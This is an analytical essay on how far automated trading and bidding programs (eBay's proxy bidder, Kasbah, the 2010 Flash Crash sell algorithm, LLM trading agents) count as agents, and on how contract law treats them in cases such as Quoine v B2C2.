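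Chavez and colleagues simplified the programs for this trial after early tests suggested that people felt uneasy about handing a purchase to software they couldn't predict. They concluded that users' trust, more than the technology, limited how sophisticated such programs could be. They also had each program look for the best price currently on offer before making a proposal.

Participants created 625 programs, and 510 of them made deals. Just before the close, the organisers added their own programs to hand out leftover goods, which may have helped some of the others succeed. Among programs buying mugs, 90% of the anxious ones and 65% of the frugal ones made a deal, but the anxious ones paid about 45 bits on average and the frugal ones about 25. This is what one would expect from the curves. But for most other goods, frugal programs succeeded most often, probably because participants kept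 intervening. Each participant changed or deleted programs 6.5 times on average during the day, so the results reflect the users' haggling as well as the curves.

In the middle of the day, somebody spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch. People hurried to the kiosks to change what their buying programs would offer, and the price of watches plummeted. It recovered once they learned the rumour was false. The programs could not have reacted to the rumour themselves, because each program's price depended only on the time and its owner's settings.

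Participants mostly understood their programs and seemed to enjoy the trial, some so much that they skipped talks to follow every move, even though delegating was meant to spare them that work. This evidence is informal, from conversations and from students who stood by to help, and nobody had real money at stake. Several participants bought more than they could pay for because their programs followed instructions literally. Each program kept within its own limit but did not account for what its owner's other programs were spending.

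### What the user leaves open

On eBay, the user leaves nothing open. Once Rosa has entered $50, the rule specifies exactly one correct bid for her at every moment.

A Kasbah seller fixed the asking price at every moment, but did not choose which buyers the program approached first or which of several good offers it took. Chavez and Maes said that how to achieve the goal was "left to the agent", but the programmer had already made most of those choices, and the random order of turns determined some of the rest. The original program first approached buyers it had never contacted, then whichever had last named the highest price. These rules were implicit goal parameters, so when Chavez changed the code to look for better offers, the same four settings began to produce different sales.

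### A sealed letter

One could argue that an automatic bidder only transmits its user's decision. Suppose Rosa and Tom bid for a camera by sending sealed letters to an auctioneer. Rosa offers up to $50 and Tom up to $40. The auctioneer sells Rosa the camera for $41, one dollar more than Tom's bid. She would pay the same on eBay, yet nobody would say that her letter decided anything.

The obvious reply is that eBay's software bid $41 for Rosa because Tom had entered $40, whereas a letter stays the same whatever Tom does. Rosa didn't choose the $41 or see Tom's bid, and she may have been asleep at the time.

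But she could have written a different letter: "Bid a dollar more than anyone else, up to $50." A clerk who carried this out would also respond to bids she never saw, and would still have nothing to decide, because her instruction covers every case in advance. On the narrow question of who decides, the comparison with a letter fits eBay well, but it fits the first version of Kasbah less well. When that program took the first of two acceptable offers, it wasn't transmitting the seller's decision, because the seller had never made one. The programmer's rule had already settled the choice, so the program didn't make the decision either.

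The reply is stronger as an argument that the software acts. eBay's bidder runs for days, responds to what happens in the auction, and affects what it must respond to next, since Tom may answer $41 with $45. Franklin and Graesser's payroll program failed on the last point, and a letter does none of these things. So one can hold that the software acts for Rosa even though she made all the decisions.

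Tom's possible answer also shows a flaw in the comparison with sealed letters. Everyone can watch the price rise on eBay, whereas sealed letters stay shut until the auctioneer opens them. Many bidders react to other bids, but the advice to enter one's true limit early assumed that they wouldn't.

### The last ten seconds

Suppose Tom never enters his real limit. He bids $30, watches the auction, and raises his bid whenever he loses the lead. If Rosa enters $50 early, he has days to respond. If she waits until the last few seconds, a practice known as sniping, the auction closes before he can respond.

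*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared eBay with Amazon, which also ran auctions at the time. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed moment. Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid, so someone like Tom could always respond. In each case below, Rosa gives the software the same $50 limit.

| Tom's real limit | Rosa bids early on eBay | Rosa bids in the last seconds on eBay | Rosa bids in the last seconds on Amazon |
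|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | Pays $46 | Pays $31 | Pays $46 |
| $55 | Loses | Pays $31 | Loses |

Sniping is risky because a late bid may not arrive in time. According to Roth and Ockenfels, about 4.5% of the bids placed by eSnipe, a service that snipes for its users, failed in September 2000. If the camera is worth $50 to Rosa and Tom's limit is $45, bidding early gains her $4. Sniping gains her $19 if it works, or about $18 on average at that failure rate. But if Tom had entered his $45 at the start and let eBay bid for him, Rosa would pay $46 whenever she bid, and waiting would only add the risk that her bid arrived too late. The best way to use a very simple bidding program therefore depends on how other bidders use theirs.

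Roth and Ockenfels collected 480 auctions from late 1999 and early 2000, half from each site and divided equally between computers and antiques. On eBay, 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions received a bid in the last five minutes, against about 3% of either kind on Amazon. In the last minute, the count was 89 of eBay's 240 auctions and 1 of Amazon's. (They measured Amazon's late bids against the time at which the auction would otherwise have closed.)

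Procrastination alone would have produced late bids on both sites. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon. The higher figure for antiques suggests a further motive. An expert who bids early signals to others that the piece is genuine, so experts have a reason to wait. Field data can't rule out that different kinds of people chose the two sites, but *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) reports controlled experiments in which the ending rule alone produced the difference.

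Sniping can be automated too. eSnipe's *How much do you bid for me?* explains that the service submits the user's maximum to eBay in the final seconds, and eBay's own software then bids up to that amount. If every bidder did this, nobody could respond to anyone else's bid, and an eBay auction would be much like a sealed-bid auction. The resemblance therefore depends partly on when people bid, which depends on the closing rule.

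eBay has begun to change that rule. Shopifreaks' *eBay applies Extended Bidding to every auction in Australia on August 17* (2026) reports that any bid in the last minute now resets the clock to 60 seconds, and that eBay says its pilot led to higher final prices on many popular listings. Roth and Ockenfels's results had pointed the same way, at least for goods that don't take an expert to value. Elsewhere, eBay still described the feature as a limited test in August. A minute is also much less than Amazon's ten, so it mainly helps bidders who are watching at the end.

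Steiner (2026), in *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?*, describes an argument among eBay users over whether extended bidding will help sellers at buyers' expense. One commenter, who buys collectibles for a company, usually has 125 to 225 snipes waiting with a sniping service. This buyer expects extended bidding to make the business nearly impossible, although the service could still place exactly the same bids.

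## Trading algorithms that follow fixed instructions

An eBay bidder who enters $50 can't pay more than $50. Some trading software has no such limit. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures in roughly twenty minutes, at whatever prices the market offered, while US share prices collapsed and then recovered. A program like this can have enormous effects while deciding very little, so it is a good case for asking whether effects have anything to do with agency.

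### Three programs that sell

Trading algorithms differ greatly in how much they determine for themselves, and a stop-loss order determines the least. Suppose an investor owns shares that trade at $40 and places a stop-loss order at $36. Her broker's software does nothing while the price stays above $36. As soon as the shares trade at $36 or less, it sends a market order, an instruction to sell immediately at the best price available.

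The $36 price triggers the sale but doesn't guarantee what she will receive. On a quiet day she might get $35.95 a share, but if bad news comes overnight and the shares open at $31, she gets about $31. She could instead use a stop-limit order, which would prevent a sale below, say, $35, but if the price suddenly dropped to $31, she would be left holding the shares.

An automated adviser manages a whole portfolio. It typically asks a new customer about her age, her savings and how she would react to a loss, and turns her answers into a target, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. It trades when her holdings drift outside a band around the target. With a band of five percentage points either way and $10,000 to start with, the rule works like this:

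| Share prices | Value of shares | Value of bonds | Portion in shares | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | $7,200 | $4,000 | 64.3% | None |
| Up 30% | $7,800 | $4,000 | 66.1% | Sell $720 of shares and buy bonds |
| Down 50% | $3,000 | $4,000 | 42.9% | Sell $1,200 of bonds and buy shares |

The robo-adviser's rebalancing band does the same job as a thermostat's switching band. The 60% target for shares is an implicit goal parameter if the customer only answered questions about herself and never chose the figure. The adviser determines when to trade, how much, and often which holdings to sell. When share prices fall, the adviser buys shares, while a stop-loss order on the same shares would sell them. Neither program forecasts prices, so the difference comes entirely from their rules.

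If a large institution offers 75,000 contracts at once, buyers will notice and lower their bids. An execution algorithm therefore splits the sale into many small orders. One common type sells a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume. If that percentage is 9% and the market trades 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm places orders to sell 1,800 in the next.

This program sets the size and timing of every small order, far more than the stop-loss order or the adviser does. But the person who launches it has already chosen the method, and could have picked a fixed timetable or a lowest price instead.

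### What happened on 6 May

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

Markets were already nervous that day because of bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each was worth about $55,000. The company's execution algorithm aimed for 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. According to the CFTC and SEC, the crash then went like this:

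1. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts, along with other buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, so they now competed with the algorithm for buyers. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
3. All this trading raised the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.
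4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth, but their net purchases came to only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, and the algorithm went on selling until about 2:51.

The algorithm used only volume to decide how much it could sell. This is reasonable in ordinary conditions, because heavy trading usually means that plenty of people want to buy, but volume was badly misleading in the fourteen seconds before the pause. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in that time but added only 200 to their holdings. At nine per cent of volume, their trading alone would have allowed the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

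The algorithm's own sales could also raise the volume it measured. Suppose the rest of the market trades a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, and other firms resell each contract that the algorithm sells *k* times within the minute. If the algorithm sells *s* contracts a minute, the total volume is 20,000 + (1 + *k*)*s*. The rate settles where *s* is 9% of that total:

s = 0.09 × 20,000 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

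| Times other firms resell each contract (k) | Contracts the algorithm sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,000 |
| 4 | about 3,300 |
| 8 | about 9,500 |
| 11 | no steady rate: sales keep growing |

This simplified model assumes that the algorithm always finds buyers, and nobody has measured *k* for that afternoon. But it shows how the same instruction can produce a slow sale or a very fast one, depending on what other traders do with the contracts.

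Unlike the feedback in a working thermostat, this feedback could make things worse. In bringing its share of the volume to 9%, the algorithm could widen the gap between the number of contracts for sale and the number anyone wanted to keep.

### What happened to people's stop orders

The E-Mini's fall spread to individual shares, and falling prices triggered stop-loss orders. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a speech that September that individual investors' stop-loss orders triggered between 2:30 and 3:00 totaled an estimated $2 billion or more.

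Each triggered order became a market order as buyers were disappearing. Brokers usually pass small customers' orders to wholesale firms, which fill many of them from their own holdings. That afternoon, according to the CFTC and SEC, many of these firms sent most of the orders to the public exchanges instead. In some shares, the only bids left there were "stub quotes", offers to buy at a price such as one cent. Trading firms post them to meet a duty to quote a price and don't expect anyone to accept.

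If the investor with the stop at $36 had been among the unlucky, her order might have sold her 100 shares for a total of one dollar, half an hour before the price was back near $40. The software would have followed her instructions exactly, because her order set no minimum price.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier. If her shares had been at $40, the exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $10 but not one at $20. A stop-limit order at $35 would probably have protected her, because it would not have sold at $20 and she would still have owned the shares when the price recovered. If the crash had lasted, she would have been left with the loss.

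### What the seller never specified

The fund company's order also set no minimum price. Selling all 75,000 contracts 1% lower would have cost about $41 million, yet no setting slowed the algorithm if the price fell by 1% or even 5%. The order set no minimum time for the sale either. The sale would take 42 minutes if trading volume stayed at 20,000 contracts a minute, but only 14 minutes at 60,000 a minute. No setting distinguished buyers who would keep the contracts from firms that would resell them within seconds.

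The company's history suggests that the trader did care about the price, although someone who fears a crash may want to sell at once, whatever the price. The CFTC and SEC found that the company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

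Financial Planning, a magazine for investment advisers, reports that the trader picked the volume-only algorithm from a pull-down menu. It quotes Andrei Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, who called this "an unfortunate selection when markets were already under stress".

So the client probably did want a decent price, but the program had no representation of that wish. The price limit had no value, unlike the spam filter's hidden threshold, which an engineer had set for the user. A human broker with the same order might have phoned the client at 2:44 to ask whether she still wanted to sell. The broker could have inferred the wish from what people who sell shares generally want, whereas the algorithm could use only its settings.

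### Did the algorithm cause the crash?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed the official account the day after the report's date. It said the orders were legitimate and in line with normal practice. It also said the seller made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling as the market rallied. CME Group had an obvious interest in defending its market and its customer, but the last point agrees with the regulators' own figures. The regulators reported that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves about 40,000 for the recovery.

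The 5% figure is also less of a contradiction than it looks, because a seller can make up a small share of all trading and still account for much of the imbalance between selling and buying. CME Group compared the seller with everyone who sold, including firms that bought and resold the same contracts many times. The CFTC and SEC looked at net sales by investors who were changing their positions for longer than a few moments. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while similar investors on the buying side bought about 50,000 net. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, which was over 40% of those net sales and more than the 30,000 gap between net sales and net purchases.

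CME Group and the regulators disagree more deeply about whether volume indicates liquidity, which is how easily someone can sell without moving the price. CME Group says the 9% target let the order "dynamically adapt to market liquidity". The regulators reply, in effect, that high volume isn't a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market, and the trading just before the pause supports them.

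The market data firm Nanex went further than CME Group. Waddell & Reed, the fund company the press identified as the seller, gave Nanex its trading records, hoping to clear its name. According to ai-CIO, a publication for institutional investors, Nanex concluded that most of the selling came during the rebound and that the real cause was other firms' aggressive reselling. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* adds that Nanex found none of the seller's trades near the start of the crash.

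Nanex also described the algorithm as "very well behaved" and "careful not to impact the market", and said that it stopped completely when prices fell sharply. The program therefore seems to have responded to price, although the official report says it didn't take price into account. Both accounts could be right, because Nanex says the algorithm only posted offers above the current price and waited for buyers. Buyers reach such offers quickly when prices rise but not when prices fall fast, so the algorithm could have stopped selling during a sharp fall without having any rule about price. This would also explain how it fell behind its 9% target in the worst minutes. It could still have sped up, as the regulators claim, since a smaller share of a much larger volume can be more contracts per minute.

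Academic work divides the blame differently. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) used the exchange's record of every transaction that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. If so, those firms were also following their usual procedures in conditions that didn't suit them. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying in one market and selling in another when prices differ. Without arbitrage, a large seller in one market depends on the buyers in that market. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, though it is disputed whether they mattered much.

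The critics dispute how much damage the algorithm did, but they accept that it sold a percentage of trading volume and had no price limit.

### Four properties and one sell program

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. They decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. Instead, they list four properties that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

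- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal that people give it without concrete instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or rest on predictions over a long period.

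The paper's example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the summary herself. A system that needed only the topic, and then found and compiled the papers, would be more agentic than the search engine because it would determine more of how the review is done.

The sell program gets very uneven scores:

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
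| Underspecification | Low | The 9% rule fixes how to sell, minute by minute |
| Directness of impact | High | Orders reach the market without anyone's approval |
| Goal-directedness | Fairly high | It works towards 75,000 contracts and a 9% share |
| Long-term planning | Low | It looks back one minute and makes no forecast |

The program scores low on underspecification because Chan and colleagues use the term for a system's ability to work out the method for itself. The trader's order left out a lot, but gaps in the instructions aren't enough if the program can't fill them. This one had no way to choose a sensible lowest price, so it sold without one.

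Some execution algorithms could score higher on planning than the program that ran on 6 May. They estimate how their own sales will move the price over the next few hours, then spread the sales out to balance that cost against the risk of waiting. Each order therefore depends on the orders planned for later. The 6 May program needed to track only how many contracts it had left to sell and how many the market had just traded.

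### Whether impact makes an agent

The sell program does best on directness of impact, which by Chan and colleagues' definition does not depend on the amount at stake. The program sold $4.1 billion of futures, but the same code with an order for 75 contracts would have been just as direct. The amount does greatly affect risk, since a sale of 75 contracts couldn't have disturbed anyone.

Placing orders directly might still matter to agency. If the program had sent each order to a clerk to check and submit, the clerk would have decided whether to sell at 2:44 and could have refused. Without the clerk, no human decides about that particular order. One might conclude that the program decides instead, and that removing the human therefore makes it more of an agent.

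Trading without human approval doesn't show that a program is an agent, because its instructions may leave it no more to decide than eBay's automatic bidder has. A mousetrap also kills mice without anybody's approval, and nobody thinks that requiring its owner to pull a string would make it less of an agent.

Chan and colleagues can answer the mousetrap example because they say the properties count "particularly in combination". Directness adds a lot to a system's agency when the system also chooses its methods, because those choices then take effect unchecked, but it adds little when the system makes hardly any choices. That seems right, so the sell program's high score on directness adds little to its agency.

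Their remarks on factory robots are harder to accept. They say that many such robots are "autonomous but do not have agency" because they work inside a factory and affect only the product they are making. But how far a system's effects spread isn't part of any of the four definitions. On an ordinary afternoon, the sell program would also have affected little beyond its own sale. On 6 May, running the same code, it may have affected people who had never heard of the E-Mini. If spread counted, the program would have become more of an agent that day because other traders were nervous, and it is simpler to say that it became more dangerous.

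Chan and colleagues keep impact on the list because they want to anticipate harm. They use the word "agency" partly to resist the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, and they separate agency from bugs. The sell program doesn't fit this use of the word well. It had no known bug and followed a simple rule, but nobody controlled the outcome. People can lose control of a system's effects even when the system has no real freedom, if it acts quickly in surroundings they don't understand.

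### Traders that bid at random

A good outcome, like a bad one, is poor evidence about what a program pursues. The economists Gode and Sunder (1993) showed this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They set up five small markets in which each buyer knew what an item was worth to him and each seller knew what it cost her. They measured a market's efficiency as the percentage of the greatest possible total profit that its traders achieved.

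Business students traded in these markets, and so did programs that named prices at random. The programs had no memory, made no predictions and didn't try to profit. In one version, they could name any price from 1 to 200, including prices that would lose them money. In the other, they drew only from prices within their budgets, so a buying program never offered more than the item was worth to it and a selling program never accepted less than its cost.

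| Traders | Average efficiency, roughly | Range over the five markets |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 98% | 90% to 100% |
| Random programs within a budget | 99% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| Random programs without a budget | 78% | 49% to 90% |

The result therefore came almost entirely from a single rule about losses. For example, if two buyers value an item at 100 and 70, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 120, the highest possible total profit is 60, from one trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40. The price doesn't affect this total, because a higher price just moves profit from the buyer to the seller.

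Without a budget rule, all four may end up trading. The items are worth 170 to the buyers and cost the sellers 160, so the total profit is only 10. With the rule, nobody can buy from the seller whose cost is 120. The only possible mistake is that the buyer at 70 gets the item that costs 40, which makes the profit 30 instead of 60. This is less likely than the buyer at 100 getting it. If each buyer draws one random bid between zero and his value, the buyer at 100 bids higher 65% of the time.

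The random programs were pursuing neither efficiency nor their own profit. The students weren't pursuing efficiency either, since each wanted to make money for himself. Under the market's rules, both kinds of behaviour produced nearly the same efficiency, so an observer who saw only those figures might think the programs were skilled traders.

Other measurements did distinguish the random programs from the students. The programs' profits were further from what economic theory predicts for each trader than the students' were. The students' prices also settled down over successive rounds as they gained experience, while the programs kept no information from earlier rounds. So the experiment shows that total profit in a well-designed market is the wrong measure for detecting a goal, but not that behaviour can never reveal one.

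The same caution applies to Nanex's praise of the sell program. If the program stopped selling while prices were falling because nobody took its offers, then the way it placed orders protected the market, and "careful" describes that result rather than the program's aim. Similarly, a customer whose portfolio grew by 8% last year can't conclude that her automated adviser was pursuing growth. The adviser may only have kept 60% of her portfolio in shares in a year when shares rose.

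### When a language model picks the strategy

A language-model agent could replace the trader who used the pull-down menu. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that these agents can devise a trading strategy as well as carry it out, and adapt it more than narrow trade-execution software can. If a fund manager told one to protect a portfolio against trouble in Europe without pushing prices down, the agent would have to choose what to sell, how much, how fast, and what to do if the market started to fall. The trader made most of these choices in 2010, but she seems not to have decided how to respond to a fall.

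On Chan and colleagues' scale, that raises underspecification from low to high, and planning may rise with it. Directness needn't change, since the sell program already sent its orders without approval. It could even fall if the fund manager required the agent to ask before each trade. Stein similarly separates an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. Giving an agent a trading tool therefore doesn't by itself let it choose a strategy. An agent told to sell 100 shares at two o'clock has fewer decisions to make than the execution algorithm did.

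Tools that let AI agents place trades already exist. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent, rather than just read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of use. One of them lets agents place trades through the trading platform MetaTrader, and its use is concentrated in Cyprus. But Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever placed a trade, or whether it chose the trade itself.

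In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had language models compete in a simulated stock market. He told some to act as value investors, who buy shares that look cheap, and others to follow price trends or to act as market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time. The models followed these strategies consistently, choosing only the individual orders themselves. The simulated market also produced bubbles and other features of real markets, but given Gode and Sunder's findings, this is weak evidence about what any one model was pursuing.

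Some researchers now reserve the word "agent" for systems with this wider freedom. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used Chan and colleagues' four properties to select 67 products for a public database. It also required that a system be able to take on a diverse range of open-ended tasks. That would exclude the sell program, and also a language model that could only trade, however freely it chose its strategy. Breadth of tasks isn't one of the four properties, so the index's test is stricter than those properties alone.

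A language model in the trader's place may well pick an execution algorithm from the same menu, because simple software can split a sale into thousands of orders quickly and with little computing power. The model would then make the choice, but the program would still sell its 9% by a fixed rule. Stein warns that many agents run on the same underlying models, so their mistakes may coincide, though the large-scale risks remain mostly theoretical. If hundreds of agents picked a volume-only algorithm on the same afternoon, each algorithm's sales would raise the volume that the others were measuring.

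## How the law classes software that acts without human review

Two trading programs can make a deal before either owner knows about it. If one owner then refuses to pay, a court has to decide whether there is a contract. In such cases, lawmakers and judges have mostly asked whether a person reviewed the transaction, whether anyone consented to represent anyone else, or who wrote the program's rules, rather than whether the program pursues a goal. They can class the same program differently depending on which question they ask.

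### The "electronic agent"

American contract law has counted very simple programs as a kind of agent since the turn of the century. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automatic tool that, at least partly "without review or action by an individual", starts an action or responds to electronic records or to what another party does. Congress passed a similar federal law in 2000, and Whitaker's *ESIGN & the UETA* (2001) lists "electronic agent" among the terms that the federal law adopted from the Act with no material change.

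The definition depends only on whether a person is involved, and doesn't mention goals, planning or learning. In the drafters' main example, a car maker's computer orders parts whenever the information it receives falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order because it falls within the supplier's own limits. Both programs are electronic agents. If an employee at the supplier checks and accepts each order instead, only the car maker is using an electronic agent.

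eBay's automatic bidder and the broker's stop-loss program both fit this definition easily. So does a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month and pays everyone, although Franklin and Graesser used payroll software as their standard example of something that isn't an agent.

The definition, read literally, covers a spam filter, which responds to electronic records without anyone's review. But the Act applies only to records and signatures that relate to a transaction, meaning dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government. Neither a filter that discards a chain letter nor a thermostat that switches on a boiler is taking part in a transaction.

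The filter can still affect a transaction. Suppose a supplier emails a price increase to a customer who has agreed to receive notices that way, and her filter moves the message to junk. Under the Act, she has received a message once it enters a system she uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if nobody knows it is there. The drafters compare this to someone who never reads a notice that came by post. She can open the junk folder, so she has probably received the notice, but this is harder to say if the filter deleted it on arrival.

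### Contracts that nobody read

Under the Act, two electronic agents can also form a contract between their users, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A program and a human can form one too.

The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that a contract can't exist unless a human intended it at the time. In their view, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. When Rosa entered her $50 limit for the camera, she intended to buy it at any price up to that. If the software bids $41 for her three days later while she is asleep, the contract is between her and the seller, and the software isn't a party.

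AT&T's digital receptionist is less straightforward. If it accepts a delivery window from a courier, the AT&T customer is probably bound, because the drafters say that a machine's actions bind its user. But the Act applies only to people who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that they have agreed. The Act also leaves other law to decide whose act a particular record is. If the receptionist accepted a window that the customer had ruled out, she might argue that the mistake was AT&T's.

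The Act's official comments describe the term "electronic agent" as "limited to a tool function". The person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The word "agent" in the Act therefore identifies a kind of tool that can keep dealing with other people after its user has stopped paying attention. It doesn't imply that the program represents anyone in the way an estate agent does.

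The drafters assumed that such programs could do only what their preset programming allowed. They thought it conceivable that later programs would learn from experience, change their own instructions and so act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition accordingly, they said, but they didn't say what the legal consequences would be. A language-model agent that chooses its own trades already meets the definition, because nobody reviews the trades. A court that reinterpreted the definition would presumably have to reconsider whether the user of such a program is responsible for everything it does.

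### Ether at 250 times the market price

The Act does not change the ordinary law of mistake, which normally depends on what the parties knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard that law is to apply when both parties use programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed around 98% of the market-making trades there. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. His program read the 20 best orders on the exchange and passed a price through a chain of strategies to decide what to offer. The chain would have failed with no orders to read, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

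In April 2017 the fallback price came into use:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the exchange gradually ran out of such orders.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software compared the positions of two customers, who had borrowed ether from Quoine, with the few orders that were left. It concluded that they might not be able to repay, and automatically placed market orders to buy ether for them.
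4. B2C2's program, which also had too few orders to read, offered ether at the fallback price or a fraction below it.
5. The customers' orders used up the cheaper offers and then reached B2C2's, which produced 13 trades at about 250 times the market price.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

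The trades resemble those of 6 May 2010, when stop-loss orders with no minimum price were matched with "stub quotes" that nobody expected to be filled. The orders from Quoine's customers had no maximum price, and they were matched with an offer from B2C2 that nobody expected to be accepted. The American exchanges cancelled the worst trades in 2010, but Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible.

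### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article on the case, explains that under Singapore law a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A related rule in equity, the branch of law that softens strict rules for fairness, can also apply when the other party ought to have known.

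Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine asked the trial judge to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange on 19 April. It argued that a human seller who heard someone agree to pay 250 times the going rate would surely have realised something was wrong. The judge thought this approach wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to contract through programs.

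The judge looked at what Boonen had known when writing the program, because the program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could not develop its own response to new conditions, so in his view the only relevant thinking was the programmer's.

On appeal, a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports, but rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held its bitcoin on trust. On the question of mistake, they too focused on the programmer, asking whether he had known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer and whether he had acted to take advantage of that, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020).

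The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the majority on appeal extended the period to the point when the programs made the contract. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that the exchange was running out of orders, and had left his program on in the hope of a windfall, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

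Boonen had no such knowledge. The trial judge accepted that he chose the fallback price chiefly to keep the program running, and that he never saw a real possibility that anyone would pay it. He first set it at "a very high number", then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He didn't know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. The judge called his programming opportunistic, because it left B2C2 well placed if something unlikely happened, but not sinister.

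The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that only a serious error could have produced them, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. On his approach, a company doesn't gain a legal advantage by using software in place of a human who would have noticed the error.

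### What "deterministic" leaves out

The majority's test fits the view that a program is a tool, because courts can apply it without asking what the program itself knew. Companies that trade by algorithm can also predict how it will apply. But a programmer may not be able to foresee what a program will do, even if it is deterministic. Boonen knew that an empty market would trigger the fallback price, but he didn't foresee that Quoine would forget to update a program, or that the company's software would then buy at any price for customers without asking them.

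The court described a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses. These two properties don't always occur together. Even when a spam filter has learned from thousands of messages and then stopped learning, so that its responses are now fixed, its engineers may have no idea what it will do with a given message until they run it. If a trading program had learned its prices this way, a court could examine its programmer's state of mind and find that the programmer never thought about prices.

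It would be harder still with a program that keeps learning after its release, since nobody may have foreseen the rule it was following on the day of the trade. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the program works. Its weakness is that a judge has to decide how much the imaginary trader knows. A trader who knew only the price might reach a different conclusion from one who also knew about the passwords.

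In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without a natural person having to review them or intervene. This definition is close to the American one, and it also covers both programs with fixed limits and programs that learn.

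Under the Model Law, a party also can't rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. The two customers on Quoine's exchange could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. It is less clear whether B2C2 should have known this, because the Singapore judges disagreed about whose point of view to take. The Model Law's wording seems closer to Mance's approach, since it refers to what a party should have known rather than what its programmer had in mind.

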